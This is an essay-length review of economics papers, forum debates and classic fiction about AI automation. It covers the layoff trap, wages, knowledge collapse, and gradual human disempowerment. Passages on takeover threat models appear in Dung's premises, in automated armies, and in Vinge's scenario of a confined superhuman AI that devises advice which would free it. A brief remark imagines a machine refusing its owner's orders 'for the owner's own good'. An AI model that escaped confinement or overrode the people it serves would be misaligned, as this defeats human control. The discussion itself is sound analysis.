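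The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product. If they spent half, the ten firms would automate 63.6% of positions instead of 66.5%. The gap disappears only as the share they spend approaches 100%. That condition is hard to meet in a single industry but easier in a whole economy, where owners can spend their profits on other products or on building a data centre. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model with many industries to show a larger problem, because a laid-off worker cuts back on everything. That is plausible, but whether owners' savings return as spending depends on investment and interest rates, which the model leaves out.

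Fornaro and Wolf include both. They find a similar externality, since each firm in their model ignores the sales other firms lose when it automates. If the central bank and government do nothing, automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to capital owners, who save more. Sales fall, firms invest less, and the economy can enter a slump even as its productivity rises. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers eventually consume more than before because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share.

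This is a serious objection to treating the layoff trap as inescapable, though Fornaro and Wolf doubt that a central bank could manage alone. Automation at first reduces the demand for labour, so keeping everyone in work requires lower real wages. Employers seldom cut nominal pay, so real wages fall through higher prices, and the bank has to tolerate inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which the bank cannot easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. In the layoff model, a subsidy of 0.315 for each position a firm keeps human would affect its choice exactly as the automation tax does. The two papers thus support similar policies, but Fornaro and Wolf warn of a slump that good policy can prevent, and they do not predict that one will happen.

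Another weakness of the layoff model is that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure everyone's gains and losses in money. They concede that this understates what people can buy when AI raises output, but it also does so in the basic version, where firms produce the same quantity however many people they replace, so a fall in spending only lowers the price. If the price in the example starts at 1, the lowest at which the firms do not make a loss, it falls by 23%. Workers lose 47% of their money income but only about 30% of the amount of the product that they can afford. They would lose 14% if firms automated the efficient share, so over-automation still hurts them. But buyers whose income comes from outside the industry gain from the lower price, and the paper's claim that everyone loses leaves them out.

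The model predicts that profits should fall in competitive industries while firms lay off many people, whereas standard models predict higher profits from cheaper production. Mass layoffs had not appeared in the national figures by the spring of 2026, when the Yale Budget Lab described the American labour market as largely stable (Fortune, 2026). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that they have identified a vulnerability but have not diagnosed a crisis.

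### Wages when machines can do almost everything

The layoff model looks at one wave of automation. Other economists ask where wages end up if the waves continue until machines can do nearly every task. The task model can give a first answer. Suppose that all the machines together can do ten times as much work as all the people, and set the wage without machines at 1. In Fornaro and Wolf's production function, output per worker is then

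*Y*/*L* = (10/*J*)^*J* · (1/(1 − *J*))^(1−*J*)

Multiplying by the workers' share, 1 − *J*, gives the wage:

*w* = (10(1 − *J*)/*J*)^*J*

| Share of tasks that machines do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 91% | 1.0 |

At first automation makes people richer, because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Once about half the tasks are automated, further automation lowers wages as more people crowd into fewer tasks. Automation stops at 91% of tasks, or ten elevenths, because a worker then costs no more than a machine for the same work. Below this point, having more machines would raise the wage at any given level of automation, so wages can keep growing if people build machines fast enough and the remaining tasks do not run out too soon.

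*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds the same rise and fall in a fuller model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do. Tasks in the model differ in complexity, and machines master the simpler ones first. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can get, and enough of them lie far beyond what machines can do, wages can grow indefinitely. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a scenario in which full automation takes 20 years, with wages growing at first and collapsing before the end, and a faster scenario in which it takes five. Both timelines are assumptions based on guesses that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the model's results are not evidence for them.

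*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy and growing food. In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. Growth can continue without more of the other work, which Restrepo calls "supplementary" and which perhaps includes crafts and hospitality, so some of it may be left to people.

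In either case, nobody will pay a person more than a computer would cost to do the same work. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. The same happens in the example above once machines can do every task. The wage stays at 1, but workers receive 9% of all income when machines have ten times the workforce's capacity, and 0.1% when they have a thousand times.

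Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be no lower than in an economy without AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn more in that zone, moving them there would raise the economy's output, which contradicts the assumption that competitive markets already arrange production efficiently.

The comparison is with an economy that has no AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that today's workers already live with partial automation, and that it is unclear whether they would gain from automating the rest. The table supports their point, since a worker who starts in the 50% row loses two thirds of her wage by the time automation stops, even though she ends no worse off than if machines had never existed.

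Restrepo acknowledges that the proof of this floor can fail if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the AI-free zone would have to outbid the rest of the economy for them. For example, a farmer who could feed herself in 1800 would still need a field, and its owner may prefer to rent it to a data centre. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) take this possibility seriously in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. They call labour economically redundant if a machine that can replace a person costs less than the person needs to survive. Nobody could then live on a market wage, even though the economy would be richer than ever.

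Korinek and Juelfs argue that a society that wants the greatest total welfare should respond by phasing out work, starting with the people who produce least and like their jobs least, because they give up the least by stopping. Many welfare systems do the opposite by requiring people with low productivity to work for their benefits. Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional basic income, which would also let people keep working if they value the structure or companionship. They accept that there may be a case for encouraging work if it benefits others, for example by keeping politics stable, but conjecture that societies would find better ways to provide those benefits.

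How abruptly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo finds that firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although some groups of workers earn less for a time. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, an occupation can lose its scarcity value as soon as a new system can do the last of its tasks, which would give an accountant, for example, little warning. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, and add that automation could be slow because replacing people often costs more than employing them.

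### Comparative advantage and the human touch

Economists often argue that people will have work even if machines do everything better. They base this on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least other work. Suppose that in a day an AI agent can close 100 sets of accounts or hold 20 client meetings, while an accountant can close one set or hold one meeting. The agent is better at both, but it gives up five sets of accounts for each meeting it holds, while the accountant gives up only one. Total output is therefore highest if the accountant holds meetings.

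This shows that the accountant can have a job, but it may not pay enough to live on. If a day of the agent's time costs $40, it can hold a meeting for $2, and no client has a financial reason to pay her more than that. Comparative advantage protects her wage much less if anyone can rent another agent than it did when machine time was scarce and expensive. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage does not require each side to specialise completely. When a small country trades with a very large one, the large country may produce both goods and set their prices. In this comparison, people are the small country and AI is the large one.

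A stronger reply is that some buyers want a person to do the work. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs", where employers hire people simply because they are human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see human struggle and no amount of computing could replace it. Restrepo doubts that this preference goes very far, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacks the human touch. Both views can be right, since people care more about having a human run a race than having a human read a scan.

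If some services require a person, the $2 ceiling does not apply to them, and their price depends on how much people want to spend. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, explains that as automated goods get cheaper, people may spend a growing share of their income on things machines cannot provide, so the few remaining human tasks could pay well. If people always spent a fifth of their income on human services, workers would receive about a fifth of all income, and Restrepo's labour share would not fall to zero. Nobody knows whether people would keep spending this way. The buyers would also mostly be people who own machines, so the size of this market would depend on how widely that ownership was spread.

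Francois also argues that one kind of work would remain even if machines were better at all production. Machines pursue goals that people gave them earlier, and people's values change. A society that instructed its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare might decide by 2050 that animals matter too. People would then have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to each other and agree on new instructions. This could occupy many people in a society that gave everyone a say, but a small ruling group could do it alone, so the amount of work depends on how the society governs itself.

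### Relying on AI and wearing down shared knowledge

Automation can also do harm that doesn't show up in wages or profits. When an accountant works out how a new tax rule applies to a client, she learns about both the client and the rule. She may then explain the rule to colleagues or write about it online, which adds slightly to what the profession knows. If an AI agent gives her the answer for that client, she has less reason to work it out herself, and if she doesn't, she has no new understanding of the rule to share.

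*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a model on this idea. A good decision requires general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. General knowledge makes case knowledge useful, so people have more reason to put effort into learning when the community knows more. AI supplies case knowledge directly, so better AI gives people less reason to learn. Each person ignores what her effort adds to the shared knowledge, because her contribution is tiny and mostly benefits others. This externality is like the one in the layoff trap, but it affects shared knowledge instead of customers' spending.

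In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge *X* changes from one generation to the next as

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *be*) + *d*

where *e* is the effort people make to learn, *b* is how much this adds to shared knowledge, and *d* is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. When *X* is small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort of about (*d*/*b*)*X*². But the reward for effort also shrinks with *X*, roughly in proportion to its square root. Whether people still make enough effort depends on how strongly they respond to rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a field whose knowledge has become very small recovers if people respond weakly and loses the rest if they respond strongly. The boundary is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

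Where people respond more strongly than this, knowledge could collapse even without AI if it fell below a certain level. More accurate AI raises that level, and once the AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting level. People then have excellent advice about their own cases but no longer know enough to use it. This happens even though each person is right to rely on the AI, given what everyone else is doing.

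The most accurate AI may therefore not be the best one for society. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy of temporarily banning agentic AI so that public knowledge can recover, then permanently capping its accuracy. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, which is a much easier policy to defend. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Baumann and colleagues likewise find, using a separate model, that reliance on AI can leave people worse off than they were before AI existed.

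The case for a cap depends on how strongly effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate this response, and that curiosity or professional duty could keep people learning. An elasticity above 4 is a very strong response. The best evidence of any response comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website for programmers, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have moved their discussions to private places, and that people may use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and share the results. If they did so on a large scale, the mechanism would fail.

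Kallel and El Louadi also challenge the assumption that AI does not itself add to general knowledge. AI has already helped scientists design new proteins, as Acemoglu and colleagues mention. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI produces some general knowledge on its own, the stock of that knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it can still settle at a low level.

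Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns only for personal benefit. Real communities include older people who teach because they want the next generation to do well, and AI does not reduce that motive. These teachers would add a fixed amount to *be* in the equation, so knowledge could not fall to zero. But a small fixed amount would again only prevent total collapse, and the supply of such teachers can shrink. The partners in the accounting firm could teach bookkeeping because they had once been juniors, and the firm no longer hires juniors.

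## The argument that people lose influence when their work is no longer needed

In Restrepo's model, workers end up with a vanishing share of a very large income. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people would lose more than income. They reason that firms and governments treat people well partly because they need them, and that AI will remove the need. In 2022 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a narrower version of this argument, that workers whom machines can replace "become increasingly dependent on those who control the technology" (quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues extend the point from workers to people in general, and from wages to the state and culture.

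### Five premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six core claims. The argument is easier to test as five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they run on people's work and thinking.
2. AI will become able to do almost all of that work and thinking at lower cost.
3. Competition will punish firms and governments that keep people in roles AI could fill.
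4. When people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, they find it harder to keep their influence over the other two.
5. Eventually people can no longer win their influence back.

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, sue or stop buying a product. They also have implicit influence, because institutions cannot run without people. A president who wants to steal an election needs clerks to falsify the count and soldiers to clear the streets, and some of them may refuse. A firm has to offer wages that attract staff, and other firms then make what those staff want to buy. Culture also depends on people, because a song or a religion lasts only if somebody keeps passing it on. Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how much it contributes to people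 being treated well.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the most concrete account of how competition would push people out of work. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that works 20% faster and 10% better than a firm's junior employees and costs $10,000 a year for each employee it replaces, a saving of at least 80%. The firm first stops hiring juniors, as the accounting partners did. It then uses a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs, and with each better system it removes a more senior layer of staff. Eventually only the top executives remain, and some boards replace them too. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement" and admit that the last stage is the most speculative.

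Governments face competition too. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that Western governments will not slow AI down, because they fear falling behind China and because they have promised pensions and health care that they cannot pay for without faster growth. The US government's unfunded obligations over the next 75 years total about $79.5 trillion.

The fourth premise matters because people normally use one institution to correct another. Voters make governments restrain firms, and newspapers expose what governments do. If a firm earns more by replacing its staff, it can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour AI, and AI-written media may persuade voters to accept those laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could then lose influence over both the institution they want to correct and the ones they would use to correct it.

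The claim that people could not recover, which is part of Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment, has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe how recovery gets harder. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to go further with a simulation in which institutions neglect slow problems for urgent ones and hand more and more decisions to machines. People's capacity to govern falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. But Sahoo assumes that there is such a point and that each loss speeds up the next, so these dates are consequences of the assumptions, not forecasts.

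### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may get richer, but their share of all resources shrinks until they have little influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get what they need to live, even though the economy as a whole is richer than ever.

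Suppose people receive all income today, and their income grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10% a year because machines increasingly produce for other machines. After thirty years, people have 2.4 times their present income, but the economy is more than 17 times as large, so their share of income has fallen to 14%. They are disempowered only in relative terms, and many might not mind.

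Suppose that the price of land keeps pace with the economy. People can then afford only 14% as much land as before. Relative disempowerment can therefore turn into absolute disempowerment even if nobody takes anything from people, because they can be outbid, as a farmer might be for a field that a company wants for a data centre. How far this goes depends on how much of what people need stays scarce. A household that spends most of its money on software and medical advice would do much better than one that spends most of it on rent.

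### No ill will, but one further premise

The argument doesn't require anyone to wish people harm. The accounting partners want to stay in business, their clients want lower fees, and the agent does the books as instructed. This distinguishes it from older arguments about AI takeover. Dung's *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* (2024) also concludes that humanity will lose power permanently, by 2100, but two of its four premises are that somebody will build powerful AI with goals its designers did not intend and that such a system would find it useful to disempower people. Kulveit and colleagues rely on neither premise, and hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

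They do need one premise that is easy to miss. Imagine a government that cares only about its own interests and is deciding whether to spend *g* per person on schools and hospitals. It gains *T* in extra tax, because healthy and educated people earn more, and *D* by avoiding strikes and revolts. If it cuts the spending, it loses *V* at elections and in the courts. It therefore spends the money if

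*T* + *D* + *V* > *g*

Suppose *g* is 10, *T* is 8, *D* is 3 and *V* is 4. *T*, *D* and *V* add up to 15, which is more than *g*, so the government builds schools. If AI makes people's work worthless, *T* falls to zero. If machines also do the policing, *D* might fall to 1. The sum is then 5, which is less than *g*, so the government closes the schools.

However, it would keep them open if elections and courts could make it lose more than 9, or if AI made teaching and medicine so cheap that *g* fell below 5, which is quite possible for anything that does not depend on scarce land or energy. The argument therefore requires both that people lose their economic value and that votes, property and law fail to make up for the loss, either because they stay too weak or because they weaken as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken, because officials have to count the votes and police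 have to enforce the judgments, and both have so far been people with interests of their own.

### Rule by machines or rule by their owners

People could also lose influence to other people. Carvalho thinks this is the more pressing danger, and asks "who controls those who control the AI". The essay explores a worst case, which Carvalho calls a tail risk. In it, the American government exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, finances them, and guards their models as military secrets. The companies then buy up suppliers and customers. Firms that have dismissed their staff and rebuilt their operations around AI cannot refuse a price rise, so much of the economy is in the same position as the accounting firm. The companies could also punish a political opponent, or a whole country, by refusing service.

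This concentration depends on AI staying expensive to develop. Carvalho concedes that such concentration became less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that anyone could download. But the essay's second mechanism doesn't depend on the number of AI companies. Feudal lords exploited their peasants but needed them to grow food and run their estates. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food, build its houses and teach its children. The family no longer needs workers or customers, and because it buys and sells nothing, the state has no transactions to tax. Carvalho concludes that such an elite would have no material reason to pay for a basic income.

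Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. In what they call the intelligence curse, powerful actors who get their wealth from AI lose the incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as rulers of some oil states have less reason to invest in citizens whose work they do not tax. They add that people could no longer rise through talent. A poor but gifted programmer can now found a company that displaces a richer company. If anyone with money can buy better programming than hers, those who are rich when AI arrives may keep their position indefinitely.

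| | Who holds power at the end | What people lose first | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly nobody human | Their role in running institutions | Limits on AI's role and stronger human oversight |
| Carvalho | Owners of AI and their political allies | The elite's dependence on them | Competition policy and democratic reform |
| Drago and Laine | States and companies that control AI | Their economic value and chances to rise | AI that ordinary people control |

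When Kulveit and colleagues' paper came out, one of its most detailed critics on the forum LessWrong accepted that power could become dangerously concentrated but doubted that it would pass to machines. If AI-run companies make enormous profits, the critic asked, "how did the shareholders lose their purchasing power?" The critic argued that companies today mostly serve their shareholders, even though few shareholders know what the companies are doing. On this view, somebody should get massively rich and could then choose what the machines produce, and the critic asked for a plausible story in which nobody gets that rich.

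One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the critic's assumptions failed completely, and expected the assumption about AI rights to fail first. If AI systems could own property, their profits would not have to go to a human shareholder. Owners might also lose influence by spending their wealth on things other than shaping the future. Another participant in the debate cited an argument about a world in which AI with its own goals holds 1% of resources and uses all of it to shape the future, while people use a tenth of theirs. The AI would then have about 9% of the influence, which is a large gain, but people would still have the other 91%, so spending habits alone do not explain how they would lose control entirely.

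The critic's objection therefore holds against the most extreme version of the thesis. Whether owners or machines end up in control may make little difference to somebody who owns no shares, but it matters for policy. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would help a great deal if owners are in control, but if machines run the companies and shareholders only collect dividends, it would make people richer without giving them back control.

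### Votes, property and command of the army

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an earlier LessWrong essay, argues that formal rights would not hold. Its title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. In its scenario, 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, and they can trade among themselves and ignore everyone else. A strike achieves nothing because nobody wants the labour, and a revolt fails because a robot army can be relied on to fire on the crowd. The owners might still share their wealth, but only out of kindness.

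In the discussion below the essay, one sceptic pointed out that states collect taxes by force, so they don't rely on kindness. Voters would keep their formal power over the state. The owners depend on formal power too, since nearly all their wealth consists of legal titles that the police and courts enforce. AI that reliably obeys whoever has the legal right to command it would strengthen a government that commands the army at least as much as it strengthens a capitalist. The sceptic also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour receives about 60% of income rather than none.

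The essay's defenders answered that institutions rest on people needing each other, and that without that need they would last only for a while, out of inertia. They also argued that a coup today requires many people to keep a secret and follow illegal orders, whereas one person with full control of an automated army would need no accomplices. The sceptic had already conceded that revolts and the large number of people in an army now act as a check, and that societies would need stronger formal checks to replace them. Both sides think a great deal depends on who can give orders to automated soldiers and police, but they disagree about whether democracies will settle that in time.

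*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation through which AI agents could be held liable, supports the sceptical view. In response to the objection that such corporations would speed up disempowerment, it notes that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true at first, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that those powers may not keep working.

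*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process, and should do so before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. But the tax would also make the state depend on machines for revenue, which is the condition the paper warns about. The tax would protect people only if the law gave them a claim on the money that later governments could not easily cancel.

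### Advice from an aligned machine

Several participants in the LessWrong debate doubted that gradual disempowerment could happen if researchers solved alignment cheaply. If everyone had an AI adviser that faithfully served them, they could ask it whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. People do not want to end up powerless, and good advisers would warn them and help them coordinate.

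One reply was that an adviser who serves a person's preferences also serves her preference for a quiet life. She may not want to question her beliefs, change her habits or hear bad news about 2050. An adviser that respects those wishes is aligned with her in the ordinary sense, even if she later regrets it. A developer could instead build one that pushes her to be wiser, but then the developer has decided which of her wishes count, and she has less control than she appears to have.

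The participant who made this point was unsure how much weight to give it. A fair counterargument is that people who listen to good advice keep their influence, so only those who ignore it lose out. That loss happens once and need not grow, but it could still be large. If only 1% of people listened, humanity might keep a hundredth of the influence it could have had.

Good advice also does not remove competition. As in the layoff trap, the accounting partners could know that replacing their juniors is bad for the profession and still be unable to afford to keep them. An AI might help them draft an agreement with their rivals, but somebody would have to enforce it. Aligned AI therefore weakens the argument considerably where the problem is ignorance, but less where people cannot trust each other to hold back.

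### Slow adoption and organised resistance

Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions, sceptical managers, high costs and weak competition could slow the replacement of workers. Firms that sell prestige or personal relationships may keep their senior staff for a long time. A slow transition would give governments time to notice what is happening and change the law.

But adoption that starts slowly can speed up later. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can combine human and AI workers. Under some conditions, firms gradually reduce the human share of their staff as AI improves. Under others, firms staffed by people survive until AI production becomes cheaper, and the industry then replaces them all at once. In the paper's example of sudden replacement, two of the AI's three abilities rise from about 9% below the human level to about 9% above it. As AI systems get better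 at coordinating, an industry can also move from the gradual pattern to the sudden one, so that unemployment rises slowly for a while and then jumps. The model does not show which pattern real industries will follow, but it implies that a few years of gradual change are weak evidence that change will stay gradual for a decade.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues from a sociological perspective. In their account, every feedback reinforces the loss of influence, and society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. Jedlička finds this historically implausible, because people interpret new technologies, form movements for and against them, and sometimes reverse a trend that looked unstoppable. Their expectations can also change events, as when customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička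 therefore expects that anticipation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

The criticism is fair if the paper is read as a prediction, because Kulveit and colleagues focus much more on the forces that remove people than on the forces that might keep them. It is weaker if the paper is read as a warning, since warnings often prompt the resistance. People who resist may also lose. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need the strikers, so a movement that forms after most jobs have gone would have less bargaining power. Carvalho adds that facial recognition already helps local governments in China suppress unrest, and that endless personalised entertainment could keep many people from protesting.

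*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. A bookkeeper, for example, might lose her job to another person who uses AI. This could delay resistance, because the people who benefit early on are also voters.

### What earlier machines did for workers

A natural objection to this argument is that machines have replaced people's work for more than two centuries, yet workers in rich countries gained higher wages, the vote and the welfare state over the same period. *The benevolence of the butcher* replies that earlier machines multiplied what each worker could produce but, however large the multiplier, produced nothing without workers, so owners still needed them.

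The British record fits this answer. Between 1700 and 1840, according to figures Carvalho cites, the share of men working in agriculture fell from 61.2% to 28.6%, while the share in industry rose from 18.5% to 47.3%. Machines and new methods reduced the need for farm workers, while factory owners needed more people. Carvalho also stresses that better treatment came late. Western governments built welfare states partly because they feared a revolution by the workers who kept the factories running. On this reading, industrial history supports the premise that institutions serve people because they need them.

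Whether AI breaks the pattern depends on whether people will have other work to move to. Carvalho argues that displaced labourers could in the past move into jobs that required thinking, which people do better than any other animal, but that AI now takes over the thinking. But it is impossible to tell from the historical record how much of workers' political success came from being needed. They also organised, persuaded and voted, and many reforms helped children and the old, whose work no employer needed. If those gains came mainly from moral conviction or voting, they could last even if labour loses its value.

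### What to measure and what to do

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that could reveal a loss of influence early. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. For the state, one sign would be laws so complex that people cannot deal with them without AI. For culture, researchers could track how much of the most widely consumed material is produced by AI.

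These indicators measure AI's activity more directly than people's control. One company might let AI make every decision while its owner can still overrule any of them, and another might employ a human director who signs whatever the system recommends. Sienicki and Sienicki's criterion, whether people can still challenge and revise the arrangement, is closer to what matters but harder to measure. A regulator could get some evidence by requiring banks and ministries to run for a few days without their AI systems.

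Kulveit and colleagues suggest two kinds of measures. Some would limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing income from AI to support people's participation. Others would strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that represent individuals.

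Carvalho thinks slowing the technology would be unwise and nearly impossible, and would rather shift the aim of competition policy from keeping prices low to preventing any company from gaining too much control. Carvalho would also choose some legislators and minor officials by lot, which makes them harder to buy in advance, and have rich countries outside the United States build their own AI systems. Drago and Laine want to protect the world against AI catastrophes so that governments have less reason to centralise control. They also want to give ordinary people AI that augments their work, and to tie institutions more closely to citizens.

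Augmentation may protect workers only for a while. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* asks how anyone can know that the skills machines augment today will not soon become obsolete, and calls the distinction between augmentation and automation vague and under-tested. The accounting firm's first program augmented its juniors for a year before the agent replaced them.

Most of these measures would also put whoever adopts them first at a disadvantage. A country that requires human judges and managers may fall behind one that does not, so many of the proposals depend on international agreements that do not exist. Kulveit and colleagues admit that their paper offers no solution and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In the LessWrong debate, one of them acknowledged that they had written too little about how gradual disempowerment relates to a sudden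 takeover. That author is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a takeover more likely, much as races between AI developers do.

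## The willing slave: machines that serve gladly and people who stop objecting

People who had lost their influence could still live very well if machines kept serving them gladly. Vernor Vinge described the most attractive form of such a life in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He asked readers to imagine "a willing slave, who has 1000 times your capabilities in every way". It could grant its owner's every safe wish in less than a minute and a half a day, which would leave 99.9% of its time free.

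### Why Vinge did not expect the dream to come true

Vinge called the dream wonderful but thought it would probably fail. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge thought confinement would not work. He compared the machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. For every five minutes the jailers experienced, the prisoner would have about ten years to devise helpful advice that would also set it free.

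Vinge had a different objection to rules. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, so people competing with each other would favour the more dangerous machines. Whether they would depends on what the rules forbid. The accounting partners would pay extra for an agent that never invents an invoice, so competition would favour that rule. But they might prefer an agent without rules if it saved their clients money by hiding income from the tax office. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest where breaking a rule benefits the machine's owner and harms somebody else, as in war.

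Another difficulty is that "safe wish" is vague, as Vinge acknowledged by adding "whatever that means". Somebody has to decide which wishes are safe, and a machine with a thousand times its owner's abilities would be the best judge. If the machine decided, the owner would have a servant that refuses some orders for the owner's own good.

*Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the paper published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter, leaves out the willing slave. Both versions describe a less comforting future, the best Vinge could hope for, in which some people become superhuman. Those who stay as they are would be treated kindly, which might include "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", so they would give orders but others would decide how much the orders counted.

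### Butler, Forster and Huxley on comfortable subjection

Novelists had long written about the reverse case, in which people accept subjection for comfort. In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that destroyed most of its machines after reading a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The treatise argues that machines evolve much faster than animals and that many people already spend their lives tending them. If people lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more, it claims, they would die out within six weeks. According to the treatise, people would become the machines' servants so gradually that nobody would feel insulted enough to resist. They might even be better off under the machines, as long as they stayed useful to them. The theory of gradual disempowerment depends on the same condition.

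Butler also gives the opposing view through a second writer in the novel, who holds that machines are simply limbs outside the body, so a man with a spade has a longer forearm. The Erewhonians reject this view and, after haggling over the cutoff, scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years.

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. They give up their independence voluntarily, in small steps that seem reasonable to them. For example, they abolish the respirators needed to visit the surface because advanced thinkers find such visits vulgar and unproductive. Each worker knows one part of the Machine, and no one understands the whole. When the music develops odd sighs and the bath water starts to stink, people complain to a committee, which promises to forward their complaints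 to another committee. They eventually get used to the faults.

The people in Forster's story do protest when their beds stop appearing, because they cannot get used to going without sleep. But by then the apparatus that repairs the Machine is also broken, and nobody knows how to fix it. The communication system fails, then the light and air, and the people in the city die. Some exiles from the underground world survive on the surface, where they have learned to live without the Machine. They resemble the firms that kept training juniors after the accounting partners stopped doing so.

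Forster's story suggests that contentment can be dangerous even for people who care only about comfort. People learn from complaints that something needs repair. If they adapt to every fault instead, they lose that warning and may also lose the skill to make the repair.

Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) differs from both stories because human rulers create the subjection on purpose. In a foreword he added in 1946, Huxley argues that clubs and firing squads are an inefficient way to govern. An efficient dictatorship would rule over slaves "who do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude". Its subjects would first need economic security, because nobody loves servitude without it. But people soon take security for granted, so the rulers would also need four inventions:

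- better techniques of suggestion, using conditioning in infancy and later drugs
- a science of human differences, so that managers could give everyone a suitable place
- a pleasant and less harmful substitute for alcohol
- a system of eugenics to standardise people, which would take generations

Huxley set *Brave New World* six hundred years in the future, but by 1946 he thought its horrors might arrive within a century. He expected rapid technological change to cause confusion, and governments to respond by centralising power, unless a large popular movement for decentralisation stopped them.

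Huxley's rulers condition people so heavily partly because they need workers who are content to tend a machine all day. If machines did the work, a government would only need its people to stay quiet, which might take no more than security and entertainment. But it would also have less reason to keep them content, and Huxley simply assumes that his rulers will succeed in providing permanent security.

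Fiction can't show how likely any of this is, but the stories point to different remedies. Forster's people need a way out and somebody who understands the Machine, while Huxley's need protection from their government.

### Krook's well-meaning guardian

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a future with neither a dictator nor a faulty machine. AGI acts in everyone's best interests and makes better decisions than people do, so they let it choose their meals, jobs, partners and votes. Krook compares them to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery claimed to see in the South. The argument rests on four assumptions:

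1. People have free will and autonomy, and no reward can adequately compensate them for losing it.
2. AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
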